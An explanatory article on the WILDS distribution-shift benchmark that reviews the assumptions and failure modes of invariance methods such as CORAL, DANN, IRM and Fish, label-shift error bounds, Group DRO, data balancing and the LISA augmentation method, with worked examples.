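# The WILDS distribution shift benchmark and why method rankings differ across its datasets

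## Theory of invariance methods: what they assume and when they must fail

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets that tests whether a machine-learning model still works when new data differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. Researchers released the first version in December 2020 and extended it in 2021, partly by adding unlabelled data. The data come from domains, which are sources with their own distributions, such as one hospital, one wildlife camera or one user of a website.

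The benchmark covers two kinds of shift, and some of its datasets combine them. In domain generalization, the test domains do not appear in training, as when a model trained on tissue slides from some hospitals has to find tumours in slides from another. In subpopulation shift, all the test domains appear in training but in other proportions. The usual score is then worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst.

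Researchers have built many training methods to withstand such shifts, but the methods rank differently from one dataset to the next and often fail to beat ordinary training. One possible reason is that each method makes assumptions about the data that hold for some datasets and not for others. Those assumptions are easiest to state for invariance methods, which push a model to rely on what stays the same in all training domains.

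A neural network that classifies has two parts. A feature extractor turns each input, such as a photo, into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier turns the features into a label. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train both parts, minimizes the average loss over all training examples and ignores which domain each example came from. An invariance method keeps that average and adds a penalty for some difference between the training domains:

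$$\text{total loss} = \text{average loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fit to the training data is given up for similarity between domains, and at $\lambda = 0$ the method is ERM. The methods penalize different things, so each makes a different assumption about what stays the same across hospitals or cameras. When that assumption is wrong for a dataset, some of the resulting harm can be proved.

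### What each method matches

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares domains by a summary of their features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, built it for unsupervised domain adaptation, a setting in which the developer has labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain where the model will work. At each training step the network processes one batch from each domain. The algorithm then computes each batch's covariance matrix, a table of how much each of the $d$ features varies and how each pair varies together. The penalty is the squared difference between the two tables, summed over all entries and scaled:

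$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2 .$$

The basic WILDS setting provides no target data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, therefore applies the penalty between training domains and also penalizes differences in the average features. The penalty cannot work alone. If a network maps every photo to the same point, the covariances are zero in every domain and the penalty is zero, so the classification loss has to keep the features useful. Sun and Saenko chose $\lambda$ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. On a standard set of office objects in three image domains, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. The method assumes that a classifier carries over between domains once the summaries of their features agree.

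Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) replace the fixed summary with a second classifier. In the design of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, a domain classifier learns to tell from the features which domain an input came from, while the feature extractor learns to make that task impossible. With parameters $\theta_f$ for the feature extractor, $\theta_y$ for the label classifier and $\theta_d$ for the domain classifier, the objective is

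$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \ L_{\text{label}}(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(\theta_f,\theta_d).$$

A gradient reversal layer, placed between the feature extractor and the domain classifier, lets ordinary training software handle both aims at once. It changes nothing on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, so training pushes the feature extractor to increase the domain classifier's loss.

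The justification for DANN is an older theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Up to sampling error, the error in the target domain is at most the sum of the error in the source domain, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and a remainder $\beta$, which is at least the combined error of the best single classifier on both domains. DANN lowers the first two terms but cannot control $\beta$, so it assumes that one classifier can do well on both domains. Ganin and colleagues illustrate the method on two interlocking half-moons of points, with the target domain rotated by 35 degrees. DANN classifies every target point correctly, while an ordinary network does not. Each half-moon has 150 points in both domains, so the two labels are equally common in source and target.

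Matching feature distributions can count against the very feature that a model should use. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, show this with three variables, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 = \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}(1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains, while regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ gives about 0.95 in one and 0.98 in the other. Given both variables, ERM puts more than nine tenths of the weight on $X_2$ because it is a close copy of $Y$. The model then fails in any new domain where something interferes with $X_2$. CORAL and DANN do not help, because the spread of $X_1$ differs between the domains and penalizing differences in feature distributions will push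 the network away from using it.

Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariant risk minimization (IRM), which requires features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. It does not constrain the features' distribution. For the usual losses, the requirement means that the average label, given the features, is the same in every domain. Their example is a photo classifier for cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country stand in green pastures and 90% in another, the relation between green backgrounds and cows varies, so no single classifier that uses the background is optimal in both countries.

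Checking that condition exactly would mean training a separate best classifier for every domain at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, checks a slope. Multiply the model's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and compute how the loss $R^e$ in domain $e$ would change if $w$ moved slightly. If the slope is zero, no rescaling of the output would help in that domain. IRMv1 penalizes the squared slope:

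$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big).$$

In the three-variable example with squared loss, the predictor $X_1$ has slope zero in both domains. A predictor $c \cdot X_2$ can have slope zero in either domain, but it has slope zero in both only if $c = 0$. A model that ignores its input is therefore also invariant, and the ordinary loss has to rule it out. The method assumes that some useful features have a stable relation to the label, and that the training domains differ enough to expose the unstable ones.

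Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM, which checks the slope instead of the full condition, can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's motivating examples. It can then generalize worse than ERM. They also find that it is extremely fragile to sampling, meaning the difference between a finite dataset and the distribution behind it.

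Fish works on the gradients, the directions in which each domain's data would move the network's weights. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reason that if the gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$ of two domains point in similar directions, a step along either one improves the model in both, and the model is probably learning something that the domains share. Their objective subtracts the average inner product of the gradients, over all pairs of the $S$ training domains, from the ordinary loss:

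$$L = L_{\text{ERM}} - \gamma\, \frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} G_i \cdot G_j .$$

Direct optimization needs second derivatives, which take a lot of compute for a large network. Fish avoids them by copying the model, taking one small training step on the copy for each domain in random order, and then moving the original model part of the way towards the copy.

Two domains are enough to see why this works. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients at the start and $H_1$ and $H_2$ the matrices of second derivatives. After a step of size $\alpha$ on the first domain, the gradient of the second is approximately $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$. The copy has then moved by $-\alpha(g_1+g_2) + \alpha^2 H_2 g_1$. Averaged over the two possible orders, the movement is

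$$-\alpha\,(g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \nabla (g_1 \cdot g_2).$$

The first term is an ordinary ERM step. The second points towards weights where the two gradients agree better, and the algorithm obtains it without computing $H_1$ or $H_2$.

Shi and colleagues test the idea on a toy problem with four yes/no features. One feature predicts the label equally well in every domain, and two others predict it better, but each in only one training domain. ERM reaches 97% accuracy in training and 57% in the test domain, while Fish reaches 93% in both. This result depends on each misleading feature helping in only one training domain, which makes the domains' gradients point in different directions. A shortcut that helps in every training domain produces gradients that point in similar directions, which Fish rewards. For the cows that stand on grass 80% of the time in one country and 90% in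 another, both domains push the network towards using green backgrounds, at least early in training.

### Label shift: a floor under the error

CORAL and DANN have their own problem when a label is more common in one domain than in another. Suppose a yes/no task has two domains, A and B, and training has succeeded completely, so the features have the same distribution in both. The classifier receives only the features, so it answers yes for the same fraction $q$ of examples in each domain. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the true fractions of positives in A and B.

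Write yes as 1 and no as 0. The error rate in A is the average of $|\hat{Y} - Y|$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $Y$ the label. An average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so

$$\varepsilon_A = \mathbb{E}\,|\hat{Y} - Y| \ \ge\ |\mathbb{E}\hat{Y} - \mathbb{E}Y| = |q - p_A| ,$$

and in the same way $\varepsilon_B \ge |q - p_B|$. Adding the two and applying the triangle inequality gives

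$$\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B \ \ge\ |q - p_A| + |q - p_B| \ \ge\ |p_A - p_B| .$$

The two error rates sum to at least the difference in label frequency, whatever the network's size and however much data it has.

Suppose that 10% of the cases at one hospital are positive and 60% at another. If the feature distributions match perfectly, a classifier using those features answers yes equally often at both hospitals. Its two error rates then sum to at least 50 percentage points, so at least one is 25% or more. For example, a classifier with no errors at the first hospital answers yes to 10% of cases at both, so it misses at least 50 positives in every 100 cases at the second. Someone who gave the more common answer at each hospital without looking at any slides would be wrong 10% of the time at the first and 40% at the second. This total is also 50 points, so the classifier with perfectly matched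 features can't achieve a lower total error than someone who ignores the images.

Real networks match features imperfectly. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general bound that covers this case. Let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that runs from 0 to 1. Write $d_{JS}(Y)$ for the distance between the label distributions of the two domains and $d_{JS}(Z)$ for the distance between their feature distributions. Whenever the first is at least as large as the second,

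$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y) - d_{JS}(Z)\big)^2 .$$

When the label proportions differ between domains, matching the features more closely raises the lower bound on total error. The formula is more general than the direct argument, but its bound is looser. If one domain has 10% positives, the other has 60%, and the features match perfectly, the formula gives a minimum total error of only about 11 points, compared with 50 from the direct argument.

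Zhao and colleagues also note that their bound is not the tightest possible, and their own counterexample shows how loose it can be. The source data are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with positives in the upper half. The target data are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with positives in the lower half. A classifier that predicts positive between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both fill the interval from 0 to 1. The feature distributions then match perfectly, but this does not guarantee that the classes align. Here the source positives lie on top of the target negatives, so every classifier is wrong about each point in exactly one of the two domains. The two error rates sum to 100%, but both formulas give a lower bound of zero because half of the cases in each domain are positive and there is no label shift.

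The paper also reports an experiment with DANN on three digit datasets, two of handwriting and one of house numbers in street photos, whose label frequencies differ. Accuracy on the target digits rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source digits kept improving. The bound predicts this pattern, but matching target classes to the wrong source classes, as in the counterexample, could also produce it. The digit experiment does not distinguish that cause from label shift. The paper reports similar curves on deliberately unbalanced datasets, which somewhat favours the label-shift explanation.

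Among the WILDS datasets, iWildCam seems to be the clearest case of label shift. The task is to identify the animal in a photo from an automatic wildlife camera. Each camera is a domain, and the test cameras do not appear in the training data. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) reports that no camera shows more than 24 of the dataset's 182 species, and that half the cameras show fewer than five. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) also lists label frequency, lighting and background among the things that vary between cameras.

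The proof extends to many labels if the gap $|p_A - p_B|$ is replaced with the total variation distance between the two label distributions, which is the share of examples whose labels would have to change for the frequencies to match. For two cameras with no species in common, that distance is 100%. If the features have the same distribution at both cameras, the two error rates must then add up to at least 100%, so the classifier mislabels at least half the photos from one of the cameras.

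Irie and colleagues observe that methods which use domain labels have not consistently beaten ERM on WILDS, and that domains and species are closely associated. They make no causal claim and say that linking the two observations needs further analysis. This caution is reasonable because CORAL scored slightly above ERM on iWildCam in the WILDS paper's own comparison (32.8 against 31.0), whereas the argument would suggest that it should score lower.

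The floor does not apply to IRM, because IRM does not require features to be equally distributed. A feature that perfectly predicts the label satisfies IRM's condition at any label frequency, but an imperfect one does not satisfy it when label frequencies differ. Suppose a pattern in tissue slides is three times as common among positives as among negatives at both hospitals. A slide with the pattern has a 25% chance of being positive where 10% of cases are positive, and an 82% chance where 60% are. No single classifier gives the right probability at both hospitals, so under label shift IRM penalizes a feature whose biological meaning has not changed.

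### How many domains IRM needs

IRM needs more variety in its training data than many datasets offer, even when label frequencies are constant. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which every input mixes two kinds of hidden feature. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every domain. The $d_e$ environmental features also carry information about the label, but their averages differ between domains. The model fixes the fraction of positives and assumes unlimited data from each of the $E$ training domains, so any failure comes from the objective.

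When the input is a linear mixture of the hidden features, IRM's success depends on whether the number of training domains, $E$, exceeds the dimension of the environmental features, $d_e$. If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every non-trivial linear solution that meets IRM's constraint uses only the invariant features and works in any new domain. If $E \le d_e$ and the domains' averages are linearly independent, some solution that uses environmental features also meets the constraint and has a lower loss than the predictor IRM is meant to find, so minimizing the loss under that constraint will not produce the intended predictor.

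The reason is that, with few enough training domains, some weighted combination of the environmental features has the same best coefficient in all of them. Each domain imposes one equation on the $d_e$ weights, so a solution exists when there are no more domains than weights. The combined feature then appears invariant across the training domains, but nothing guarantees that it stays so in a new one. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor that uses no invariant features can satisfy the constraint and outperform the intended predictor in training, provided that some environmental features predict the label well enough.

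The threshold is hard to meet for a dataset such as Camelyon17, the WILDS task of detecting tumours in tissue slides, whose training data come from three hospitals. Three domains suffice for at most two environmental features, and hospitals plausibly differ in more than two ways. By this measure, iWildCam should suit IRM far better because it has 243 training cameras. Yet IRM scored about half of what ERM did there in the WILDS paper's comparison, so a shortage of domains cannot fully explain IRM's poor record.

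For nonlinear networks, more training domains may not help at all. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a feature extractor that outputs only the invariant features near the training domains and all features everywhere else. On the training data it is nearly indistinguishable from the ideal solution. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, and a developer would need exponentially many examples to notice the difference. In a test domain far enough from all the training domains, it gives the same answers as ERM on almost every input. If the environmental features there point the opposite way from training, it can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs. The only safeguard in this setting is a set of training domains that roughly covers the possible test domains, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would do as well in that case.

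The nonlinear theorem shows that the IRM objective permits an extractor that switches its behaviour at a boundary drawn around the training data. It gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find that function, but it does mean that a small IRM penalty on the training domains does not guarantee that a nonlinear network will ignore the environmental features in a distant domain.

### Why the right condition depends on how the data arose

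Each of the methods so far applies one condition to every dataset. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the correct condition depends on the causal structure of the data. The paper starts with an attribute $A$ that should not affect the prediction, such as whether a product review is positive when the task is to predict how many shoppers will vote it helpful. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if changing $A$ alone never changes its output, so $f(X(a)) = f(X(a'))$. We never observe the same review in both positive and negative versions, so the paper derives the properties such a predictor would have in observed data.

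In the review example the text causes the label, since shoppers read first and vote afterwards. Suppose that positive reviews and helpful votes go together because both depend on the product, with books attracting warmer reviews and book buyers clicking "helpful" more readily. The parts of the text that sentiment does not affect are then unrelated to sentiment. If a predictor uses only those parts, its outputs must be independent of sentiment, $f(X) \perp A$. DANN and CORAL approximate this condition with the domain as $A$.

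The label can also cause the text. For example, a viewer has an opinion of a film and writes a review that expresses it. The task is to predict the star rating from the review, and $A$ is the film's genre. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror, in which case a good predictor's outputs will also differ by genre. The outputs need to be independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating, which is the condition $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$. This within-class condition can also be right when the text causes the label, if the label and attribute are linked because of how examples were selected for the dataset. One of their examples is a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews, a number that only excellent horror films might reach.

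The two conditions generally exclude each other, as the hospitals with 10% and 60% positives illustrate. A classifier that flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives at both hospitals satisfies the within-class condition, but it flags 27% of all cases at the first and 62% at the second, so it fails the unconditional one. For both conditions to hold, the classifier would have to flag positives and negatives at the same rate, which would make it useless. A developer therefore has to choose between the conditions, and according to Veitch and colleagues, the wrong choice may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary.

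Two of the WILDS text datasets may well differ in whether the text comes before or after the opinion that the label records. In the Amazon dataset, the model predicts a star rating from a product review, and the opinion comes first, as in the film example. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and if that label records how readers judged the comment, the text comes first. A penalty that is right for one dataset could then be wrong for the other, though both consist of short texts with a simple label. To decide which case applies, one must know how people collected and labelled the data, which the dataset itself may not reveal.

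Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, so a predictor can satisfy the right condition and still change its output when the attribute changes. Their guarantee for new domains covers only shifts that leave the causal relations and the overall label frequencies unchanged, so it does not cover the label shift in iWildCam. Within those limits, their text-classification experiments agree with the theory.

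### Aligning within classes, or among only some domains

Matching features within each class, positives with positives and negatives with negatives, is a natural response to the label-shift bound. Two hospitals can then have different proportions of positives without a perfect classifier violating the condition. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) develops this approach. It first restates the bound and concludes that algorithms which learn invariant features and minimize source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. Matching by class also prevents the failure in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, where positives were matched with negatives.

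Class-by-class matching needs labels in every domain. In domain adaptation the target has none, so the developer has to estimate them or their frequencies. The basic WILDS setting avoids this problem because all training domains are labeled. In iWildCam, however, half the cameras show fewer than five species, so many pairs of cameras share few or no species and the penalty has little to compare. Class-by-class matching also doesn't determine what the classifier should do with weak evidence at a new site. The slide pattern that means a 25% chance of a positive at one hospital and 82% at another has the same within-class frequencies at both, and the right prediction at a new hospital still depends on how common positives are there.

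*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that invariances hold across all training domains. It starts from a score that increases with the information the features carry about the label and subtracts, for every pair of training domains, the information the features carry about the domain once the label is known. Each added domain creates more pairs, which can lower the score but never raise it, so the best achievable score never rises as domains are added. If the invariance is exact, the information about the label that the features retain never rises either.

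The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because "never rises" allows for no change, which happens if every domain shares the useful features. The lost information may also include spurious cues that an invariance method should discard, such as a green background that helps identify cows in the training data. The argument is stronger when a feature is reliable in many domains and unreliable in a few, because global invariance discards it in all of them. An animal's coat colour, for example, might be informative in daylight photos and worthless in infrared ones.

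Their remedy is a network with several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for each input. Each expert aligns features within each class, but only between the domains that the router sends to it. Further penalties balance the use of the experts and keep them different from one another. Nguyen and colleagues report better accuracy than strong baselines on DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks with shifts such as photos to cartoons. They also report that as they added training domains, a globally invariant model first gained and then lost accuracy, while theirs stayed accurate. The training budget was fixed in that comparison, so the loss could be partly due to spreading the budget over more domains. DomainBed datasets have only a handful of domains each, so the hundreds of cameras in iWildCam would be a harder test of whether the router groups domains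 sensibly.

### From the proofs to trained networks

Most of these theorems assume that the network satisfies their condition exactly, but a trained network usually satisfies it only approximately. If the feature distributions of two domains differ by a total variation distance of $\delta$, the classifier's rates of positive predictions can differ by up to $\delta$, and the lower bound on the sum of the two domains' errors drops to $|p_A - p_B| - \delta$. For the hospitals with 10% and 60% positives, this bound reaches zero at $\delta = 0.5$. With CORAL, even a penalty of zero does not guarantee the full bound of $|p_A - p_B|$, because two distributions can have the same means and covariances and still differ.

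The penalty weight $\lambda$ determines how far the compromise goes. Koh and colleagues chose the weights for CORAL and IRM by performance on a validation set from separate domains. When the penalty hurts performance, this procedure can select a small weight and produce a model close to one trained with ERM. This may be why the penalty did not hurt CORAL's performance on iWildCam, but confirming it would require measuring the trained features.

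A lower bound on one method's error also does not show whether that method is better or worse than another. The label-shift bound implies that a perfectly invariant classifier must misclassify at least 25% of cases at one of the two hospitals. An ERM model is not subject to this bound, but it may still misclassify 40% of cases at a third hospital because it has learned to rely on stain colour. The bound also applies only to domains whose features were aligned during training, which in domain generalization are the training domains. Features from new cameras or hospitals need not match, so the theorem does not bound the error there.

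A researcher could use two measurements to check whether the bound is informative on a given dataset, or whether $\lambda$ was so small that the penalty hardly mattered. Label frequencies in each training domain are available before training. After training, a new domain classifier trained on the network's features gives a rough estimate of how well those features match across domains.

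## Theory of reweighting, augmentation and self-training: what they assume

Other methods change the training data rather than constrain the network's features. Reweighting gives some examples more influence, augmentation adds altered copies, and self-training labels new examples with a first model's predictions. None of these requires features to match across domains, so they avoid the minimum error that label shift imposes on CORAL and DANN. They depend on other assumptions, and several WILDS datasets violate at least one.

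### Group DRO: training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces ERM's average with a maximum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups, such as toxic comments that mention one religion. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ for a network with weights $\theta$, the objective is

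$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

Earlier researchers had proposed this objective, and one earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at every step, which could make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for every group and raise it smoothly with the group's loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}} .$$

The network then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The number $\eta$ is a step size.

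If two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, an update with a step size of 1 multiplies the first weight by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and the second by $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$. Dividing the results by their sum gives weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, a second step would give 0.17 and 0.83, and after five steps the second group would have 98% of the weight. The shift stops only when the losses are equal or one group has nearly all the weight.

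Group DRO's guarantee covers any test population that is a mixture of the training groups. If the groups have shares $p_g$ at test time, the test loss is $\sum_g p_g L_g$, which can't exceed the largest group loss. The guarantee requires that the developer has group labels for the training data and that the labeled groups include the one on which the model does badly at test time. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that Group DRO keeps a high worst-group accuracy even when the groups are imperfectly specified.

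Group DRO also assumes that a group's loss is high because the group has had too little weight in training. Suppose annotators at one of two hospitals mislabelled a random 20% of the slides. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label, no model can get below about 0.50 at that hospital unless it memorizes the mistakes. Group DRO keeps moving weight to that hospital while its loss is the higher one, even though more training can't reduce it. Because only the larger loss counts, the objective doesn't improve when the other hospital's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.10.

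In Camelyon17 the test hospital is missing from the training data, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and Group DRO can do worse than ERM. Suppose a model has one adjustable setting, each hospital has its own best value for it, and the loss is the squared distance from that value. Three training hospitals of equal size have best values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. ERM chooses their average, 0.47, while Group DRO chooses 0.55, halfway between the extremes. At a new hospital, Group DRO's choice is better only if the best value there is above 0.51. If new hospitals resemble each of the three equally often, the average loss is 0.096 for ERM and 0.103 for Group DRO. Group DRO chooses a setting closer to the outlying hospital's best value, but there is no reason to expect the next hospital to resemble that one.

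The same objection applies to new cameras in iWildCam and new reviewers in Amazon. FMoW, where the task is to recognize land use in satellite images, is a mixed case. Its test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions, and WILDS scores models on their worst region. Group DRO could therefore help with differences between regions, but it would not address the shift over time.

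The algorithm's convergence guarantee also weakens as the number of groups grows. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected error after $T$ steps is at most roughly proportional to $m/\sqrt{T}$, where $m$ is the number of groups. Ten times as many groups would need about a hundred times as many steps for the same guarantee. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so this is only a rough guide for them.

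### When a network fits every training example

Group weights have almost no effect when a network is large enough that it can fit every training example. If the loss on each example is close to zero, so is every weighted average of those losses, and so is the largest group loss. The same network is then nearly optimal for both ERM and Group DRO, even if it does badly on new examples from a small group.

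Sagawa and colleagues demonstrate this on three datasets. Waterbirds consists of bird photos pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA asks for the hair colour of celebrities, with few blond men among the examples. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The numbers are worst-group test accuracy in percent:

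| Dataset | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | Group DRO, strong penalty on weights | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | no improvement | 77.7 |

With standard training, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples even in the worst group, and Group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. It did make a difference on the third, Waterbirds, which the argument about vanishing losses doesn't explain. The reason may be that the two methods take different paths to a perfect fit.

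The remedy was to stop the network from fitting every training example, either by penalizing large network weights a thousand or more times as strongly as usual or by ending training early. The network then makes some errors on the training data, and the group weights influence where they fall. With ERM they fall in the small groups, and under the strong penalty its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 21.3%. Comparisons at equal regularization therefore exaggerate the advantage of Group DRO, because nobody who used ERM would choose that setting. On Waterbirds, Group DRO gains about 63 points over ERM with the strong penalty but about 25 over ERM with standard training.

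Small groups remain easier to memorize than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. In the Waterbirds dataset, $C = 2$ adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

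Fixed weights are simpler than weights that change during training. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the Group DRO solution, but for neural networks such a set may not exist. The common choice is to sample every group equally often. In the same paper, this came within six points of Group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

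### How far plain balancing goes

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared Group DRO with simpler ways to balance the data. Reweighting draws examples so that each group, or each class, appears equally often in training. Subsampling deletes examples until every group or class is the size of the smallest. The paper tested each method on CivilComments and the three datasets above, using 50 random combinations of settings and five runs of each combination.

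Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for group reweighting, 78.8% for group subsampling and 80.5% for Group DRO. Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that dataset, the averages are 81.3% for both Group DRO and group reweighting and 82.2% for subsampling. On CivilComments, reweighting and subsampling both scored about two points above Group DRO. On Waterbirds, subsampling left 224 images, less than 5% of the training set, but reached 89.1%, compared with 85.5% for ERM on the full set.

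ERM did far better here than in the Group DRO paper, which reported 63.7% on Waterbirds even after a search over settings. Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for ERM and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Part of a robust method's apparent benefit can therefore come from tuning. Selecting by worst-group accuracy requires group labels in the validation data, and selecting by average accuracy instead lowered the methods' scores by 10 to 24 points.

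Balancing by class needs no group labels during training. Class reweighting averaged 76.2%, but class subsampling averaged 69.6%, below ERM. This may be because randomly deleting examples from a large class can remove most of a tiny group.

Subsampling removes examples from the training set, while reweighting keeps them all. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, unregularized training converges to the boundary with the widest margin, and only the examples nearest to that boundary determine where it lies. Positive weights leave those examples in place and so do not change the final boundary, but deleting examples can. Results for deep networks are consistent with this. When Idrissi and colleagues excluded early stopping and strong penalties, subsampling lost 1.5 points, group reweighting 12 and Group DRO 10.3.

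*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a maximum-margin linear classifier, deleting data to equalize group sizes can improve worst-group error when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group then tends to contain more extreme examples, which push the decision boundary towards the smaller group.

Balancing works best when the misleading feature dominates the data. In MultiNLI, negation words appear in only about 7% of the second sentences, so a model must also learn other features. Subsampling to equal groups would discard over 95% of the examples to remove a minor shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this is why Group DRO, which can adjust its weights more gently, beat balancing there by more than eight points.

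Equal group sizes are also a stricter target than necessary. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a yes/no label and a yes/no attribute, which together define four groups. Each group's features follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the model gives the accuracy of the best linear classifier for any mixture of the groups.

Suppose that 40% of the training photos show waterbirds on water, 10% waterbirds on land, 40% landbirds on water and 10% landbirds on land. The groups are unequal, but both kinds of bird appear on water 80% of the time, so the background does not help predict the label. In this model, the best classifier is the same as with four equal groups. With a real dataset, a classifier would also learn less reliably from the small groups, which the formula leaves out.

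The model predicts 92.1% accuracy from equal groups, and about 91.8% or more from a tenth of the mixtures on a grid. Pan and colleagues then trained networks on 343 mixtures for each of four datasets, including a subset of CivilComments, and found unbalanced mixtures that matched or beat the balanced one. They also use the slope of the accuracy formula to decide which groups to collect next. Following the slope raised accuracy faster than moving towards equal groups from three starting mixtures, which were chosen because the two approaches differed there.

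Their resampling test is weaker evidence. On one mixture of a Waterbirds variant, repeating examples to reach the formula's target gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.1%, against 36.6% for equal groups. But for ordinary undersampling, the paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% and an average over groups of only 77.7%. The worst group cannot be above the average, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

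### Mixing pairs of examples

LISA tries to break the link between domain and label by blending examples. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, build it on mixup, an older technique that averages two inputs and their labels:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

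Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Ordinary mixup pairs examples at random, while LISA chooses the pairs in one of two ways.

LISA can blend examples that have the same label but come from different domains. Blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land gives a mixed background but keeps the label "waterbird", so the background becomes a poorer clue. Alternatively, LISA can blend examples from the same domain that have different labels. If a waterbird and a landbird, both on water, are blended at 70 to 30, the label becomes 70% waterbird and 30% landbird, while the background is still water. For text, LISA blends the network's internal representations, because words can't be averaged.

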